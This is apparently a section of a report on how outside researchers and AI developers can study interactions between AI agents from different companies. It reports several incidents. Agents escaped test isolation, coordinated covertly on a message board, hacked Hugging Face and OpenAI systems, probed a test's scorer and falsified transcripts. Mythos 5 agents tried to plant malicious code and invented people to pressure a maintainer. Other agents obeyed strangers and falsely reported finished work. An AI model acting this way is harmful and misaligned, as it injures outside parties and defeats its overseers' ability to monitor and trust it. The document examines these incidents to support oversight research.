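Open-weight models are as available to developers as they are to universities. Anthropic included DeepSeek and Moonshot models in its summer simulations, and Amazon tested several rivals' open-weight models against Ergo. A developer can also gain more from these models than a university can. In a negotiation between Claude and Kimi agents, for example, Anthropic could read both agents' activations, while a university could read only Kimi's.

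A university can, however, run Kimi, Large 4 and Ergo agents together and inspect each one. That would be a full cross-developer experiment, with models from China, France and the United States, and it would not need permission from any of the three companies.

In the invented example of two safety teams, suppose open weights double both teams' cross-developer output. The developer's team would then give up 1.7 single-model results for each cross-developer result and the outside team would give up 0.7, so the outside team would keep its comparative advantage. If results from open-weight models were worth only half as much, because fewer deployed agents use those models, the teams would again give up 3.3 and 1.3 single-model results for the same value of cross-developer work.

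Discounting results from open-weight models by half may be too harsh, because some businesses use these models themselves. Fortune (2026) reported in July that rising bills were making companies reconsider where they used the most expensive closed models. Uber, for instance, had spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months. If more companies switch to open-weight models, results from experiments on them will apply directly to a larger share of the agents in use.

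### Policies that could change access

Governments could make future open-weight models harder to obtain. In July 2026, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning US policymakers about the risks of powerful open models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that after a release, a developer can no longer revoke access, update safeguards or prevent misuse. For the same reason, a developer cannot disrupt an experiment by changing or withdrawing the model partway through.

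The worry about misuse is reasonable. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. But closed-model companies also stand to gain from rules that hold back open competitors, as critics such as the Trump administration adviser David Sacks pointed out. OpenAI said that Chinese progress was no argument against openness.

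Much of the dispute was about Chinese models. US officials treated Chinese distillation of American models as theft of intellectual property. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted Chinese models to meet the same standards as American ones, although the United States had no detailed standards yet. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to all Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Ergo has since made that loss somewhat less serious, but mixed groups would still lose several of their most capable open-weight members.

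China might also restrict exports of AI technology. AsiaOne reported in October 2026 that draft Chinese controls covered 23 AI technologies but exempted technology already public through open-source releases. New open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The draft therefore seems not to affect models that are already public, though licensing could delay future releases.

Neither government could easily recall the copies that researchers already have, but a US ban on using Chinese models would force any university that obeyed it to stop using them. If only new releases stopped, a team could finish its study of Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same model, but the closed models that Kimi was meant to represent would continue to improve.

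## Who can observe real agent deployments

Researchers have to choose what situation to put the agents in, as well as which models to use. Parties other than the developers can see parts of what agents do in real use, and when agents from different companies meet, some of these parties see more than any developer. Supporters of the developers argue that only developers know which situations matter, because only they can see how agents behave in real use. The best example for this argument is an experiment on agents with conflicting orders, which Anthropic based on behaviour it had seen in practice.

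### What each party to an exchange can see

Suppose a retailer runs a buying agent on Claude and a supplier runs a selling agent on GPT. The agents negotiate an order through an online marketplace's messaging system.

| Party | What it can see | What it normally can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Claude agent's instructions, reasoning and actions, and every message it receives | The GPT agent's instructions and reasoning |
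| OpenAI | The GPT agent's instructions, reasoning and actions, and every message it receives | The Claude agent's instructions and reasoning |
| Retailer | Its own agent's instructions and actions, the messages, and whether the goods arrived | The lowest price the supplier would accept |
| Supplier | Its own agent's instructions and actions, the messages, and whether the retailer paid | The highest price the retailer would pay |
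| Marketplace | The messages, payments, complaints, and both companies' other deals | Either agent's instructions or reasoning, and perhaps which models they run on |
| Public | Prices and reviews, if the marketplace publishes them | Nearly everything else |

Both developers receive the whole conversation, but each sees only its own agent's private instructions and reasoning. If the GPT agent writes that another buyer has offered more, Anthropic can see how Claude responded but not whether the other buyer exists. OpenAI may be able to tell from the supplier's instructions, but it can't see that the Claude agent then went over its budget. Researchers need both companies' records to study the whole failure.

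A developer has both agents' private records only when both agents run on its own models. If agents are paired at random, a developer that supplies half of all agents has both sets of records for a quarter of meetings, and one that supplies a fifth has neither set for 64% of them. Even when a developer has both sets, the agents may belong to different customers, and somebody has to notice that the records describe the same deal.

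A deployer that runs agents on several companies' models has a better view of how the agents work together. It has every agent's instructions, actions and messages, and it knows whether the work was good. It often lacks their full reasoning, because developers tend to show customers only a summary. A marketplace can compare thousands of deals. If sellers' agents built on three companies' models all settled on the same price, the marketplace could see a pattern that no developer could.

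Developers also don't keep everything that passes through their systems. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered some business customers "zero data retention", under which the developer doesn't normally store prompts or answers. In 2025, OpenAI usually kept other business customers' data for up to 30 days. An automated monitor can still check messages as they arrive, but staff can't later search messages that were deleted or never stored for a pattern nobody had thought of. When a deployer runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer sees none of the model's activity.

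In the invented example of two safety teams, records of real use were the main reason to think the developer might produce 9 cross-developer results a year instead of 3. The higher figure is more plausible for failures visible from one side of a conversation, such as overspending, than for failures that depend on what both agents knew.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI both developed and deployed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, so it had as full a view as anyone could have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant them to work separately and without internet access. Agents that were stuck on their tasks found a way to use a shared internal system as a message board. They also got onto the internet,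 and in July they broke into some of Hugging Face's systems looking for help with the test.

Only OpenAI could connect this behaviour to the models' training. It found in its records that cheating and unauthorised messages between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. It also knew that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack.

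Yet OpenAI was slow to understand what it could see, as its published timeline makes clear.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first known message for other agents | Nothing |
| Late May | Got onto the internet without permission | An internal team saw an agent using the board, and some of the internet access |
| 27 June | Used the board during a test and probed the network | Responders traced an alert to the agents, but on-call staff let the test continue |
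| 4–5 July | Overloaded the system that held the board | Security staff took the system offline, but the leaders of the response didn't realise what the board meant |
| 8–13 July | Rebuilt the board and attacked Hugging Face | Nothing that led it to stop the test |
| 19–20 July | Gained control of some of OpenAI's own systems | An alert led to an investigation, which found the link to Hugging Face |

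OpenAI already had automated monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it hadn't run them on these tests. It later found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The records could therefore give warning only if a person or program read them and recognised what they meant.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported an intrusion by an autonomous system of AI agents. The company had detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data.

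The two companies worked out what had happened by comparing evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had left on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the intrusion. Its own investigation had found the address of an OpenAI system and the same account on the outside service. Even without access to the models, Hugging Face could tell that agents had attacked it, but it needed OpenAI's records to explain why.

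OpenAI could trace the message board back to 12 May because the agents were its own. If a customer's agents had built the board and OpenAI had deleted the customer's data after 30 days, an investigation that began on 20 July could have gone back only to 20 June. It would have missed the first message and the first unauthorised use of the internet.

The attack was real, but the agents weren't working under ordinary deployment conditions because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. In a later test, OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could make the models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. A developer studying its own internal tests can therefore also get a misleading picture of how agents behave for customers.

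### What the outside investigators received

OpenAI invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their work. The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises and received more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the team roughly $400,000 worth of free model use.

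They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed more interested in learning how the test's automatic scorer worked than in stealing answers. Many already knew how to produce a correct answer but wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had got it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that might help the others. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some of the agents that accepted them passed work on to others. An experiment with three or four agents would be unlikely to reveal this kind of organisation.

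The quality of the findings depended on how much OpenAI shared. At first, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For their third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the board, including some the investigators already had. They learned only then that a label they had taken for a phase of a project was the name of the agent that organised much of the work. Outsiders who receive a selection of records may misunderstand an incident even if every record is genuine.

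#### The limits they reported

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. Wijk and colleagues didn't check the claims in OpenAI's own report, including its explanation of how training contributed.

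OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, and the investigators paraphrased other passages. They wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in and that this had affected some drafting and editing decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

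The investigators estimated that their records covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts so that the recorded action differed from the real one. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, but they couldn't rule out others that were better hidden.

The largest problem was the amount of material. At one minute each, the 70,000 messages and files would take three people about 65 hours a day each to read in six days, not counting the transcripts. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading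 about.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation". Cotra told Axios that the team didn't think Sol had deceived it but had no way to confirm this. Claude or Gemini agents would have been more independent readers, but using them would presumably have meant sending OpenAI's confidential records to a rival's model.

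METR wants outside investigators to have more access than this. According to The Decoder, its requirements include running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents. OpenAI met the requirements for transcripts and interviews fairly well. The investigators couldn't search the training data, and they couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the attack and closed it even to its own researchers.

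The incident has a more basic limitation for research on mixed groups, because every agent in the attack ran on an OpenAI model. About 95% used one internal model and about 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol. Even with complete access, researchers could not have learned how GPT agents recruit or resist Claude agents.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

A week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, UK AISI, a government body, discovered agents coordinating in one of its own tests. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. The tenth was one of 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol.

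In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. An agent also posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and left instructions for using its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts. The institute saw all this because it was the deployer. It chose the tasks and ran the agents on its own systems, so it had their transcripts.

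In its summary, UK AISI doesn't name the model behind the later agents. Anderson describes the coordination as between Mythos 5 agents, which is probably right, since Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. So this, like the attack on Hugging Face, seems to be coordination among one developer's agents, although the test included models from at least two developers.

The same set-up could have accidentally led to a meeting between agents from different developers. If a GPT agent had found a Mythos agent's public messages and accepted the offer, the institute would have had both agents' records. Anthropic and OpenAI would each have needed records from the institute or the other company to see the whole exchange. Outside testers that run several companies' models on the same task are well placed to look for such meetings.

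But the institute was also slow to notice the unauthorised behaviour. It began on 25 July, and staff discovered it on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Nobody was monitoring the agents' actions as they happened. The institute stopped every run within an hour of the alert and has since searched around 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

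The people and the open-source project were real, but the institute created unusual conditions. It gave the agents internet access, asked the developers to disable some safeguards, and didn't tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules. Agents sometimes broke the rules even when they had everything they needed, so the mistake explains only part of what happened.

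#### Whether the agents thought it was real

If an agent attacks people only because it thinks they are simulated, the attack may not be good evidence of how it would behave in real use. The institute tested this by recreating the incident in a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

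Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results with other companies' models, though the problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5. They recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model has concluded that the situation isn't real. This makes outsiders' simulations more useful, because critics can't dismiss a bad result just by pointing out that the agent called the setting a test.

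UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) explains that Anthropic carried out a separate analysis and that both organisations published on 23 October. Readers could therefore compare two independent accounts of the same behaviour. For the attack on Hugging Face, they could do this only for the questions that OpenAI had agreed to. UK AISI was also able to test rival models in the same recreated situation without asking Anthropic to do it.

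### Settings that outsiders can watch for themselves

Outsiders can observe agents without waiting for an incident, by watching them on public platforms or by giving them real tools and running them for weeks.

#### Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site, similar to Reddit, on which only AI agents are supposed to post. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues report in *Agents of Chaos* that 2.6 million agents registered in the site's first weeks. The deployment is real in that many people connected agents for their own reasons and no researcher designed the conversations. Anyone can read the posts, so Moltbook is one of the few large gatherings of agents that the public can observe.

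A post on Moltbook might come from an AI agent acting alone, an agent whose owner told it what to write, or a person pretending to be an agent, and it is hard to tell which. In February 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found that Moltbook had no way to check whether an agent or a person had written a post. They also found that about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million agents registered by then, an average of nearly 90 each.

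Nobody ruled out human interference on Moltbook as a whole, and the number of registered agents is weak evidence of how many acted independently. Researchers could ask some owners to share their agents' instructions and logs, but the volunteers might not be typical. Readers also can't reliably tell which company's model wrote a post, so Moltbook may contain many conversations between different companies' models that nobody can reliably identify.

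#### Agents of Chaos

Shapira and colleagues studied far fewer agents but had far more control over them. In February 2026, they set up six agents with OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging services. Each agent ran continuously on its own virtual machine and had an email account and access to a Discord chat server. Four agents used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

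Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with the agents and trying to make them fail. They found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information, passed unsafe practices to each other, and reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. In one case, a researcher asked an agent to keep a fictional password secret from its owner and then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its email program, which cut off its access to its mail.

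The tools and the damage to the agents' accounts were real, but the secrets and many of the attacks were staged, and the agents had more freedom than OpenClaw's developers recommend. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, which takes only one example. They didn't try to estimate how often the failures occur.

The study didn't rule out human interference either, since human involvement was part of the design. People prompted most of the agents' actions and gave most of the general direction. The agents could schedule work for themselves but rarely did, and many scheduled jobs failed until a software update on 10 February. The study's website links to logs of the conversations, so readers can check what a person had asked for before an agent acted. The logs are a weaker safeguard than keeping people out, but much better than anything available for Moltbook.

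The study used two companies' models, but it wasn't designed to test how they affect each other. All four Kimi agents were on one chat server and both Claude agents were on another, so conversations within a server were between agents running the same model. Putting two Kimi agents and one Claude agent on each server would have taken almost no extra effort and produced the study's first regular conversations between models from different developers.

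#### The AI Village

The AI Village is the only one of the three that deliberately puts several companies' best models in regular contact. Its agents use computers and real websites to pursue open-ended goals over long periods. The organisers choose the goals and run all the agents, so they can see both sides of every exchange as a deployer would. Visitors to the website can browse the agents' history.

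People have influenced the village too. In 2025, visitors could talk to the agents while they worked, so an agent might have taken up a visitor's idea. Researchers can look for this in the public history, though they would have to check each case. The organisers run a single village because they mainly want to help the public understand what agents can do.

| Setting | What was real | What was staged | How far researchers can exclude human influence |
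|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook | A public site that people joined for their own reasons | Some posts, but readers can't tell which | Hardly at all |
| *Agents of Chaos* | Email, chat and computer access, and two weeks of contact with people | Secrets and many of the attacks | They can trace it in the logs |
| AI Village | Several companies' models using real websites | Goals chosen by the organisers | They can trace some of it in the public history |

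None of these agents worked for businesses that stood to lose much money. Their behavior is probably a reasonable guide to how agents handle real tools and difficult people, but a poor guide to what happens when two companies' agents negotiate a contract.

### Connecting experiments to real use

Outside researchers could make their experiments more realistic if they knew what goes wrong in practice. Public incident records already help a little. The AI Incident Database's entry on the UK institute's test lists the developers, the deployer and the people affected separately, and links to the technical report. If such entries also recorded which model each agent ran on and whom it acted for, researchers could find cases in which different companies' agents had interacted.

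Incident records still can't show how common a failure is, because they contain only what somebody noticed and chose to disclose, and they don't count the exchanges in which nothing went wrong. Governments can sometimes force a company to disclose more. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One critic of the METR and Redwood investigation's terms wanted the law to give outsiders the access and editorial independence that transport accident investigators have. That would help explain serious incidents but reveal little about ordinary use.

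Developers can search their own records on a scale no outsider can match. After four incidents in which Claude reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned a large set of transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found those four incidents and no others as severe. A developer could run a similar search for exchanges with other companies' agents and publish the totals, as far as its customers' terms allow.

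Totals of this kind would let researchers adjust their results to match real use. Suppose an outside team runs equal numbers of long and short negotiations and finds that agents deceive each other in 10% of the long ones and 1% of the short ones, or 5.5% overall. If a developer's statistics showed that only 5% of real negotiations were long, the team could estimate a real rate of 1.45% (0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1%). This corrects for the experiment's mix of lengths without anyone outside the developer reading customers' messages, but it works only if agents in the experiment behave like deployed agents in negotiations of the same length.

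Some developers already publish privacy-preserving statistics on what people use their models for. Anthropic's Economic Index, which began in 2025, uses automated tools to group conversations with Claude by the kind of work involved. OpenAI published a similar study of ChatGPT the same year. But no developer appears to publish how often its agents deal with other companies' agents, how long these exchanges last or how many end in a dispute.

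A developer that wanted to publish this would have trouble identifying the exchanges, because it can't normally tell which model wrote an incoming message. Marketplaces may be better placed to start. A marketplace could require buyers and sellers to declare which model their agents use, then publish how often deals between each pair of models led to a complaint. It already has the messages and complaints, so it wouldn't need either developer's records.
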